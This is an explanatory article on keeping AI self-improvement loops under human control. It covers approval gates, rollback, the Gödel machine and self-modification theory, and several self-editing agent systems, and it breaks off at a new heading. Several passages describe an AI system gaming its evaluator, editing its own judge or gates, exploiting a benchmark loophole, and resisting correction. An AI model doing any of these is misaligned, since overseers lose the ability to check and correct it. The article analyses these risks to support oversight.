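# Supervised self-improvement for AI systems: can learning from operational failures be kept under human control?

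## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from its failures under supervision?

Supervised self-improvement is a way of maintaining an AI system after its release. The system's failures in use lead to proposed changes, and people keep the power to approve, refuse or reverse them. Most of these systems are agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by holding conversations, looking things up and acting on other software. A typical example is a customer-service agent that can open an airline's booking database and cancel a reservation. When it makes a mistake, someone has to notice, work out why, and change the agent so that it serves the next customer better. Engineers used to do all of this by hand, but operators are now automating much of it.

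*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes an airline agent whose records show it cancelling bookings without asking the customer. An automated loop proposes one extra instruction, "confirm before any cancellation", which goes live after an AI judge approves it. The loop would be supervised if a person gave that final approval, even if software did everything else. The airline is a simulated one from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second AI model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow several pages of written rules.

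### Why operators want such a loop

Some failures appear only in use. The way an agent phrases a question affects the answer it gets, so a new agent soon has conversations that no earlier transcript contains. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a support agent for a food-delivery service, gives this as one reason to keep training a model after release. Another is that rules and tools change.

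Changing conditions are a severe problem for LinkedIn's support agent, which works in more than 36 languages. Product launches, new and withdrawn help articles, and new model versions keep changing what the correct answer is. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that even small changes like these can lead to outdated advice or broken tool calls when nobody has edited the agent.

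Correcting an agent by hand also takes a lot of labour. Wang and colleagues report that at LinkedIn, one round of manually rewriting the agent's instructions can take weeks for a single line of business. Their automated cycle takes hours to days and usually runs weekly. The agent that Wang and Qi studied solved just over half of its simulated tasks, and it failed in ordinary ways: it called the wrong tool, left out a confirmation or did steps out of order. A person can fix any one of these failures by reading the record and editing the agent, but the work grows with every agent a company hosts. Both groups have a stake in saying this because they build automated loops, though the point about scale seems hard to dispute.

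### What can change, and how much of it a reviewer can read

An agent has two parts. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers that training changes. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as instructions, memory, tools and control code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time $t$ as

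$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the harness, which consists of instructions $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In symbols it is $\pi_{\theta,\Sigma}(a \mid x)$, the probability of action $a$ in the current situation $x$. Weights and harness both shape this probability, so four words of English can change an agent's policy while every weight stays the same. (Companies also call their business rules "policies". "Operating rules" is a safer name for those.)

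The situation $x$ includes the conversation so far, any unfinished plan, and whatever else the agent discards when the task ends. An *update* is a lasting change to the weights or the harness. Suppose a customer protests about a cancellation, and the agent apologises and asks before changing her second booking. The agent has corrected itself within the task, but no update has taken place because its weights and harness will be the same for the next customer.

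*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much agents gain from retrying a failed task and from storing lessons for later tasks. It ran five agent frameworks through long streams of connected tasks in which agents could do both. Retries succeeded on only a limited share of the failed tasks. Stored lessons did not reliably raise scores on later tasks either, so a lasting change does not necessarily improve an agent.

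For the airline agent, an operator could aim at the same fault with any of five kinds of update:

| What changes | A possible repair | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Add "confirm before any cancellation" | The whole change, in plain language |
| Memory | Store a note that customers objected to cancellations they had not confirmed | The note, though not when the agent will retrieve it |
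| Tools | Make the cancellation function reject any call that lacks a recorded "yes" | The code or the tool's description, given some technical skill |
| Skills (stored routines that the agent reuses) | Rewrite the cancellation routine so that it shows the details and waits for an answer | The steps of the routine |
| Weights | Train the model on corrected conversations | The training examples and the test results, but not the change itself |

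The last row differs in kind from the others. Ren and colleagues point out that edits to the harness remain explicit, whereas training absorbs a change into the network. A reviewer of a weight update can see what went into the training and observe how the new model behaves, but the update changes a large number of weights, and no one can look up what any of them means.

A change that is easy to read can still have effects that nobody foresees. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, to make it less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later revealed a drop of 3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter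 quality controls*, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other changes to the prompt, an interaction that nobody could have seen just by reading the text.

### One failure, eight steps

A full supervised loop has eight steps: recording a failure, confirming it, finding its cause, proposing a change, testing the changed version, approving or rejecting it, deploying it if approved, and monitoring it with the ability to roll it back. Real systems merge some of these steps or use one program for several of them.

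The first step is to store a *trace*, which is a record of what the agent saw, did and caused during a task. For the airline, the trace holds the customer's messages, the reservation that the agent looked up, the call to the cancellation function, and the resulting database entry. The database entry matters because an agent can tell a customer that her booking is safe while the database shows it as cancelled. Storing traces does not improve the agent by itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines self-improvement so that a retained record counts towards it only once the record takes part in an update that the agent then reuses.

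The second step is to confirm that the recorded failure was a real one. In one scenario of the simulated airline, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The operating rules forbid changing such flights, and the test accepts only a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, instead proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flights, because the rules let any passenger change cabin class. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents it as an insightful and legitimate solution, but the company's model card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, calls the same behaviour loophole exploitation. A loop that relied on the score alone would have corrected the behaviour before anyone had decided whether it was wrong.

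The unconfirmed cancellations need the same check, even though they look like a clearer case. A customer may have opened with "cancel it, I'm sure" before seeing the details, and the operator has to decide whether that counts as consent. At the shipping company in *Trace2Policy* (2026), human auditors already review every case as part of their normal work, so confirming failures requires no extra labelling. Confirmation also helps keep bad data out of training. The system in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) identified one apparent error as a mislabelled example and excluded it.

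The airline's operating rules, which Barres and colleagues print in full, suggest a possible cause. The agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the booking database, and the rules name these actions in brackets: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class and updating passenger information. The list omits cancellation, which the rules for the online shop in the same benchmark include. An agent that treated the airline's list as complete would cancel without asking and still follow the rules as it understood them.

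That is only a possible cause. The model may have overlooked the sentence, in which case more wording might not help but training might. The tool could also be at fault, since the cancellation function leaves it to the agent to check whether the airline's conditions for cancelling are met. An engineer could test whether the missing word is the cause by adding it to the bracket and rerunning the same conversations.

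The fourth step is to propose a change. The version in service is the *incumbent*, and the changed version that might replace it is the *candidate*. Here the candidate is the same agent with "confirm before any cancellation" added to its instructions. A person or software can write such a line. The platform that Wang and Qi built sorts failures by type and matches each to a new system prompt, a corrected tool definition, a revised skill or a round of training. There is some precedent for fixing a failure by changing the wording. In the cabin upgrade case, Anthropic's model card reports that the behaviour disappeared once the rules stated that their purpose was to block every way of changing a flight, including indirect ones.

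Testing needs a *verifier*, something that scores a behaviour or a candidate. The verifier can be a program, a person or an AI model acting as a judge (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Work Agents*). When training uses the score to adjust a system, the score is called a *reward*. Barres and colleagues define their reward as a function $\mathcal{R}: \mathcal{S} \to [0,1]$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the state of the databases and the history of the conversation at the end of a task. In their scheme, a program can compare the final database with the correct one, look for required actions in the trace, or check whether the agent gave the customer certain information. A judge can also assess the conversation against a statement in plain language.

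The choice matters for the airline. If the customer did want to cancel, the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asked first, so checking only the database would miss the fault the candidate is supposed to fix. Only a verifier that examines the conversation can detect it.

The candidate must also be tested more than once on tasks that were not used to develop the proposal. Wang and Qi drew proposals from 30 airline tasks, tested on 20 others, and ran each test task four times. Repetition is necessary because the agent and the simulated customer both behave a little differently on every run. When Wang and Qi compared the unchanged agent with itself on all 50 tasks, 8 percent of the outcomes differed, so one conversation that changes from fail to pass is weak evidence of improvement.

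The *gate* is the point at which a candidate is either approved for service or held back. In a supervised loop, a person makes that decision, at least for the changes that matter. The reviewer of the airline candidate would want to see the confirmed traces, the suspected cause, the exact wording, and the results of both versions on all kinds of request, including those unrelated to cancelling. The reviewer should also consider the word "any", which may lead the agent to ask again when a customer has already seen the details and agreed, or to ask for confirmation of a cancellation that the fare rules do not allow. An extra question is a minor inconvenience compared with an unwanted cancellation, so approval seems reasonable, perhaps with narrower wording. The reviewer can also find that there is too little evidence to decide. Wang and Qi's platform treats this separately from a rejection and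 logs what is missing, so that a person can see which changes are waiting and why.

In deployment, the candidate replaces the incumbent, and a careful operator does this in stages. LinkedIn's engineers first try new ways of running the agent on new, low-traffic workflows, then extend them to established ones. An airline could first use the new instruction in a small share of its conversations and keep the old instructions on file.

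The final step is to monitor the changed system and be ready for a *rollback*, a return to an earlier stored version. The airline would count cancellations without a prior "yes", customers who give up halfway, and complaints. LinkedIn's system can return to the previous version when its safeguards fail. The loop in *Pioneer Agent* returned to its first version, which had reached 99.3 percent accuracy, after more training data made the model worse.

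A rollback can restore an airline agent's earlier behaviour, but it cannot undo harm done before then, such as a passenger losing her seat. When Wang and Qi restored a saved set of instructions, the agent's behaviour returned to what it had been, within the normal variation between runs. But three approved edits, while each was in place, had together changed the outcome of 17 percent of the simulated tasks beyond normal variation. Tasks flipped from pass to fail 20 times and from fail to pass 18 times, so anyone monitoring only the average score would have seen little change.

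Three threats most directly affect whether people stay in control of such a loop. The first is wrong feedback. A verifier that checks only the final database can reward an agent for cancelling without asking the customer, as long as the customer happened to want the cancellation. The second is drift, in which a long series of updates carries the agent away from the behaviour its operator intended, even though each update was sensible when someone approved it. The third is weak review. A person who faces a queue of short, plausible proposals with good test scores may approve a harmful one without seeing what is wrong with it.

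## How does supervised updating differ from unsupervised self-modification?

In unsupervised self-modification, a system generates, evaluates and applies lasting changes to itself with no human decision in between. This would happen at the airline if it removed the person who approves changes. The loop that proposed "confirm before any cancellation" would then also evaluate that line and put it into service, and nobody at the airline would need to know. Most of the software could stay the same. The two approaches differ in who or what writes, evaluates and deploys a change, whether the system can alter the evaluation or approval step, and whether the old version is kept.

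Authorship matters least of the five. Software can draft the airline's new instruction under either arrangement, and one written by an engineer can be just as bad. Both arrangements can also use the same AI judge, but its verdict is only advice when a person makes the final decision. Without that person, any flaw the judge misses goes directly into use.

Supervised updating and unsupervised self-modification differ in how a candidate update is approved for release. In a supervised loop, someone at the airline decides whether to release the candidate. An unsupervised loop needs only a line of code that releases any candidate that scores higher than the current version.

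Suppose the judge's instructions are stored in the same place as the agent's, and the loop can edit both. The loop could raise the agent's score by teaching the agent to ask before cancelling, or by deleting the judge's requirement for an explicit "yes". In the second case, the agent would score higher while still cancelling bookings without asking. A supervised loop may propose a change to the judge, but only people can make it.

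The airline cannot reverse an update if the loop overwrites the previous instructions, so supervision requires stored copies. But many unsupervised systems also keep copies, and these help only if someone has the authority to restore one and finds out in time that it is needed.

### Degrees of human involvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts the systems by who validates an improvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change, as when an airline manager reads a new instruction before it goes live. With a *human on the loop*, a test or a model evaluates each change automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. The airline's software might try forty instructions in a week, and staff would review the results and decide whether to deploy the new version. In a *closed loop*,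 the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Supervised self-improvement includes systems with a human in the loop or on the loop. Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare. A loop is still closed if people can only watch it, as when the airline's staff receive a monthly chart of scores but can neither stop nor undo a release.

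Chen, Wang and Qu draw a second distinction, which they treat as central. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, so nothing outside the system stays fixed. This boundary is sharper than one based on the number of people involved. As long as the evaluator stays the same, anyone can use it to compare the incumbent and the candidate, even months later. Once the system has rewritten the evaluator, a rise from 60 to 70 could reflect a better agent or an easier test, and even a diligent human on the loop cannot tell which from the scores alone.

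In one experiment described in the survey, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with nothing external to test it against. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round got them making progress again. Across the literature, self-improvement looks strongest when results are judged by a proof checker, weaker with a test suite, weaker still with a learned model, and weakest with the system's own confidence. The authors call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, which seems right given that the median age of the papers is a few months.

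A permanently fixed evaluator would be a mistake too. If the airline changes its refund rules, an evaluator that still applies the old ones will mark correct answers as wrong. The survey describes a related failure, "frame lock-in", in which a loop is honest and stable but keeps optimising something that is no longer worth optimising. Detecting this requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own. So the evaluator has to change from time to time, and the airline's control depends on people making those changes.

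Some research systems already let the evaluator change. The survey describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together because a fixed benchmark may stop being informative as agents improve. That is a reasonable motive, but it is hardest for an outsider to tell whether anything has improved when the evaluator changes along with the agents.

### Older theories of a machine that rewrites itself

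The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, ends the quotation there. A book excerpt on Bookmate shows that Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good's claim depends heavily on this condition, but his argument includes no reason to think it will hold.

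The argument also depends on each improvement making the next one at least as easy. Yampolskiy describes a case where this fails, in which a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at getting better, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

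Good did not say how a machine would know that a change to itself was an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber proposed that the machine should prove that the change is an improvement. His 2003 design starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a utility function chosen by the user, and a set of axioms that describe the hardware and the machine's entire initial code. A second program, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that a particular rewrite is useful according to the utility function. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for a better rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

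The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself. According to a later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher is legitimate if the proof succeeds. So the machine can replace its proof searcher, but the existing one must first prove that the replacement meets the original standard. People have input only once, at the start, when they write the axioms and the utility function. If the airline's utility function counted completed cancellations and ignored consent, the machine could prove that asking customers for consent wastes time.

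Nobody has got this kind of proof to work on a realistic system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, without restrictive assumptions, no one can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help a programming agent in one setup and confuse it in another. For the airline, a proof would need axioms about how customers react to being asked "are you sure?" and about how a large neural network responds to one more line of text.

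A self-modifying system might also change its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when a rational agent would do so. In their model every action has two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$: what the agent does in the world, and the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that leaves itself alone always picks $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead. The agent chooses the action with the highest value

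$$Q(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h a_t e_t) + \gamma V(h a_t e_t)\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $e_t$ is what the agent observes next, $u$ is the immediate utility, and $V$ is the value of everything afterwards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

A designer can define $V$ badly by assuming that the agent will keep its present policy even after modifying itself. Such an agent ignores the harm a rewrite could do to its later behavior, and may make a damaging one by accident. Another mistake is to evaluate the future with whatever utility function the agent will have by then. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. Typing the command has the highest possible value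 under the new function, but it is a blunder under the original one because the later agent will no longer try to win.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. They prove this for agents that can make any change at any moment, so the result also applies to less capable ones. An agent that meets these conditions can still accept a rewrite that makes it faster without altering what it does. "Harmless" means only that the original goal survives. An agent with a bad goal would protect that goal just as well and might resist its operators' attempts to correct it, which is the corrigibility problem.

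The airline agent does not compute $Q$, and nobody could write out its utility function, so the theorem is little help in predicting the agent's preferences. It does suggest that, in the loop around the agent, the current judge should score any candidate that arrives with new instructions and a more lenient judge. Otherwise the candidate can pass the same way the chess agent "wins".

### Learning guarantees and bounded capacity

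In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show when an agent with a stable goal and a proof for every change can still modify itself into something that no longer learns reliably. Their result depends on *capacity*, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

A very simple learner might use one number $x$ between −1 and 1, such as the rescaled time left before departure, to predict whether a customer will complain about an unconfirmed cancellation. Its simplest rules split this range at one point and predict "complaint" on one side and "no complaint" on the other. For any two past customers with different values of $x$, some rule of this kind fits what both did. No such rule fits three customers if those with the highest and lowest values complained and the one in between did not. The capacity of this family of rules,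 measured by its VC dimension, is therefore 2, the largest number of cases for which it can fit every possible pattern.

A richer family uses the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$:

$$H_d = \left\{ x \mapsto \operatorname{sign}\left( w_0 + w_1 x + \dots + w_d x^d \right) \right\}.$$

Such a polynomial can change sign up to $d$ times, so the family has capacity $d+1$. With ten past customers and degree nine, some rule fits perfectly no matter which of them complained, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the eleventh customer.

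Now let the learner modify itself by raising the degree by one whenever this increases its own measure of success. The old rules remain available and new ones join them, so the fit to past data never gets worse. Each step looks justified. With no limit on the degree, however, the capacity of everything the learner can reach grows forever. Wang, Dorchen and Jin write $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)$ for the set of all models the agent could arrive at by modifying itself in pursuit of utility $u$. They prove that the set is learnable if and only if

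$$\mathrm{VC}\left(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)\right) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K.$$

"Learnable" here means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to come close to the best model in the set, whatever the population of customers looks like.

The bound applies to the whole set of reachable versions, not to each version separately. In the polynomial example, every version has finite capacity, but their union has infinite capacity. The agents in this theory change themselves only when they can formally prove an immediate gain in utility, but a provable gain on the data at hand can still take them past the boundary.

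Wang, Dorchen and Jin offer a remedy with two gates that a candidate must pass to replace the current system. It must stay inside a family whose capacity is at most $K$, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. Its error on those data must also be lower than the current system's by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ allows for sampling error and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best achievable is 10 percent and $\tau$ is 2 points, at most ten changes can be accepted.

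The guarantee holds only while the gates stay in force. An agent that can edit its own gates may benefit from weakening them, and a second gate to protect the first would also need protection. The paper calls this requirement *gate integrity* and does not claim to have solved the regress. It suggests making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring that every change to the gate preserve the capacity limit.

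The theorem omits much that an airline would care about. It assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging population, but changing rules and customers are a main reason to run an improvement loop. It treats one kind of modification at a time unless someone defines the combined set of reachable models. It counts errors without weighting them by how much they matter to the operator. Learning can also succeed without the theorem's guarantee. Large neural networks have enormous capacity and often predict well anyway. A real computer has finite memory, so the set of models it can reach has finite capacity, but that capacity can still be far too large for the available data to support. The lasting lesson is probably the one about gate integrity, which holds whether the gate is a person or a program.

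### Two systems that test themselves

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang and colleagues replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. It began with one simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. Only the code around the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could change. In each of 80 rounds, a selection program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined logs of its own failures on a programming benchmark, proposed a feature, and added it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted 10 test tasks, and 50 more if it could still edit code. The best candidates attempted 200 in total.

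On SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs from Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes were mostly sensible engineering, such as viewing a file by lines instead of all at once, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. They also worked with a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent, which makes it less likely that the system had only adapted to the quirks of one model.

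An agent could enter the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that admitted only improvements would have excluded that line. This is a good argument for a permissive archive in research, but not for giving customers weaker versions. A permissive archive can also keep unsafe programs.

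In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues went further and let a model edit its own weights. During the "day", the model, Qwen3.5-27B, carries out household chores in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It has 50 steps for each chore and may write at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text) per step. At "night", it receives records of 128 practice runs, can read all its weights and overwrite most of them, and may ask for up to 20 rounds of tests on itself.

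On the second of four nights the model found that 1,366 of its 4,418 recorded steps had ended without any action, because its reasoning had run into the token limit. It compared its internal activity in concise and overlong replies and took the difference as a direction $u$. Two edits elsewhere in the network had no effect, and one in an early layer seemed to make replies longer. The model reversed the sign of that edit, tried several strengths, and settled on

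$$W \leftarrow W + 10\,u u^{\top} W,$$

which changes one of the network's 1,184 blocks of weights. A final check on 256 tasks that it had not been able to use all night showed 6.3 percentage points fewer wasted steps, and the model kept the edit. On the other three nights it kept nothing. On the fourth, its own small tests had shown more completed chores, but the reserved tasks did not confirm this.

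On new tasks the edited model completed 45.2 percent of its runs, up from 41.6 percent before the edit, a gain of 3.6 points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 5.2). It did better on 60 percent of the tasks and worse on 29 percent. Fan and colleagues describe the result as continual, recursive self-improvement, which is a strong claim to base on a single accepted edit. The 512-token limit also partly caused the fault, and an engineer might simply have raised the limit. Still, the model diagnosed a real problem in its own behaviour and repaired it without any training.

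| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-upgrading embodied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the change? | The parent agent, in its own code | The model, in its own weights |
| Who judges it? | A fixed programming benchmark | The model's own tests, then a run on reserved tasks |
| Who admits it? | A program | The model, after it sees the results |
| Can the system alter the judge or the gate? | No, the selection program is outside the code it edits | It cannot touch the reserved tasks, but a kept edit changes the model that takes the next decision |
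| Does the old version survive? | Yes, in the archive | Yes, because the edit can be subtracted again |

Neither system needed human approval to keep modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes, and did not deploy the resulting agents, but no one had to approve an agent before it produced the next. Fan and colleagues present the lack of human involvement as an advantage. Both loops are therefore closed, but they are also bounded, because researchers chose the tests and the systems could not rewrite them. A system may still find ways to score well on any fixed test without improving.

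In the embodied agent, much of the safety came from the researchers' choices. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion parameters, edited its weights without requesting any tests. When it ran out of turns, the final check ran anyway, the edit failed, and the model withdrew it. The tests also became stronger after the first night, presumably because the researchers changed them. From the second night on, short comparisons had to cover at least 64 tasks, enough to distinguish an effect from chance. The only edit the model kept came after this change.

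The model could change the weights it used to make decisions. On the third night, all its reasoning, including its decision on whether to keep another edit, ran on weights it had altered on the second. This did no harm here, but over a longer series, a model could slowly become more lenient in judging itself even if the exam stayed the same.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents* also make the procedure that generates modifications editable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues list among the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. People still chose this criterion, but it differs from the one in the original design.

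### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could say that all these systems lie on one continuous scale, and that "supervised" just means they get a bit more human attention. People wrote the benchmark for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the final check for the household agent, so both relied on some human judgement. Meanwhile, in a supervised system, an airline manager who approves two hundred instructions in one afternoon has hardly judged any of them. The scale would even include human scientists working with ever better software, who Yampolskiy notes already form a kind of indirect self-improving system.

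Attention and the share of the work that software performs do vary by degree, but a single scale misrepresents how these systems differ. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates how long a change lasts, how much of the system can change, and how much of the loop the system completes by itself, and notes that these need not increase together. The household agent completed its entire loop by itself but made only one small edit. A supervised airline loop could retrain the entire model every week and still wait for a person each time.

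Some of the differences are also yes-or-no questions at any given moment, such as whether a candidate can enter service without a person's decision and whether the loop has permission to edit its judge. The answers may depend on the kind of change. If wording fixes go live automatically while new tools wait for approval, the airline's loop is unsupervised for wording fixes and supervised for new tools. The overworked manager weakens supervision, but she can still refuse the next instruction, and her employer can give her fewer to read. If the loop can release changes without her, giving her more time to read will not restore supervision until someone removes that permission.

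## How does a supervised loop turn a failure into an approved update?

The Chinese company Meituan runs a supervised loop with real customers. Its delivery service Keeta uses an AI agent to handle refunds, late orders and missing items in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 until Meituan began replacing GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, which would be cheaper and faster and which it could retrain on its own schedule. Jiang and colleagues describe the new model, CARE-31B, in an October 2026 technical report.

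Their engineers started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model with 31 billion weights, and trained it on filtered conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled. The result, V0, could follow Keeta's procedures but made mistakes in situations that those conversations had not covered. From then on, CARE-31B served part of the traffic, and the engineers trained it on examples drawn from its own failures. Five rounds produced V1 to V5, each of which served for one to two weeks.

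An outside frontier model inspects CARE-31B's conversations, looks for the causes of failures and writes repairs. Jiang and colleagues used an outside model because they expected a model that judged its own failures to reinforce its own errors. Staff fix faulty tools and rules, and a person approves each release.

### Confirming the failure

Inspection runs around the clock. A screening model first ranks conversations by how suspicious they look. A low rating or repeated requests for a human can raise a conversation's rank, but neither proves that a failure occurred. The top-ranked conversations then get a close examination, along with a sample of borderline and low-ranked ones. Without that sample, inspection would keep finding only the kinds of failure the screening model already detects.

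An analyst model writes up each case and ties every claim to evidence in the trace. A separate reviewer model challenges the write-up and returns one of three verdicts: bad, expected or inconclusive. Only cases confirmed as bad can lead to training. Neither model is given the agent's version or anyone else's scores for the conversation, so both have to judge the behaviour itself.

Jiang and colleagues follow two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia through this process. In one, a customer had cancelled an order because the driver was late, and complained twice that the refund had not arrived. The agent never gave a refund status, and the app displayed a card for an order from a different merchant. The lookup tool had returned no order number, and in that situation Keeta's operating rules allow the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order. The reviewer rejected the first write-up,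 then accepted a corrected one that classed the behaviour as expected rather than as a failure.

In the other conversation, a customer had paid for desserts that the merchant never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from another merchant and reported that it had arrived. The customer objected that this was the wrong order. The agent acknowledged the correction but then showed the card for the same old order, which the customer confirmed. The agent finally transferred the customer to a human without ever checking the dessert order. The reviewer confirmed this as a failure, and the whole inspection took 18.5 minutes.

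### Finding out what to repair

The agent handled the dessert order badly, but the lookup tool also kept returning the old order's number after the customer had corrected it. If the tool caused the failure, retraining the model would teach it to work around the fault without fixing the tool.

Attribution means deciding between such causes. The outside model collects the trace, the rules and tools in force at the time, any recent changes to them, and a record of whether training had covered similar situations. Where possible, it reruns the conversation, varying one element at a time. If the error disappears once the tool works, the case goes to an engineer. If the model repeats the error with sound rules and working tools, the case goes to training. A case with no clear cause stays labeled "unknown" and is put on hold. Jiang and colleagues do not say how attribution settled the dessert case.

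The earliest defect determines where a case goes. If a tool returns the wrong order and the model then makes two mistakes, the case still goes to the engineers, because the model was working from false information.

*CoTrace* (2026) gives a simple rule for a similar problem in agents that work through a computer's command line. When an agent fails a task after one of its commands goes wrong, the rule calls for training if the agent saw the error message and typed the identical command again. If the harness never showed it the error, the harness should be changed. Both runs receive the same failing score, so a loop that kept only scores could not distinguish them.

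Attributing failures is difficult even for specialised methods. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the goal as finding the decisive step that introduced the failure, and notes that language models used as judges can be unreliable on long traces. The search method in *FALAT* (2026) found that exact step in 46.0 percent of the algorithm-generated traces in a standard benchmark and 29.1 percent of the harder, hand-crafted ones, compared with 37.3 and 17.0 percent for an earlier method.

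These figures do not apply directly to Keeta, where the outside model can rerun conversations and consult the rules. But Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate their own attribution is, and acknowledge that its errors pass into training. This is a serious gap because every later step depends on attribution having found the right mistake.

### Cutting the trace and writing the repair

A failed conversation is poor training material as it stands. Everything after the first mistake happened partly because of that mistake, and a better agent would never have reached those later turns. Jiang and colleagues therefore cut the trace at

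$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : a_t \notin \mathcal{A}^{*}(h_t, c)\,\},$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything it could see at that moment, $c$ stands for the rules and tools in force, and $\mathcal{A}^{*}$ is the set of acceptable actions. In words, $t^{*}$ is the first step at which the agent did something unacceptable. For the dessert order, this was the reply about the wrong merchant. If attribution blamed the model, the training input would contain the customer's complaint and the name of the right merchant, but not the later correction or the failed ending.

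Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then proposes a replacement for that single decision, changing as little as possible. It can see how the conversation ended but must not include that information in the reply. Suppose a status tool returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing the food. The replacement can remove the claim about the kitchen, but it can't add the order's true status if that was discovered only later, because the agent would then learn to make claims that the information available to it doesn't support.

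The repair must also follow the operating rules that applied on the day of the failure, even if Keeta has changed them since. The agent reads its current rules in every conversation, so the aim is to teach it to follow whatever rules it receives. Training examples from several versions of the rules should help, though Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested this.

A program checks that only the one decision has changed, and an independent verifier checks, among other things, that the mistake was the model's own, that the repair corrects it and that the new reply obeys the rules. A repair must pass every check. Passing shows that the new decision was acceptable at that moment, but it doesn't show that the conversation would have ended well. The round that produced V5 had 280 repairs left after limiting near-duplicates, such as very similar replies to repeated requests for a human.

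### The model as its own teacher

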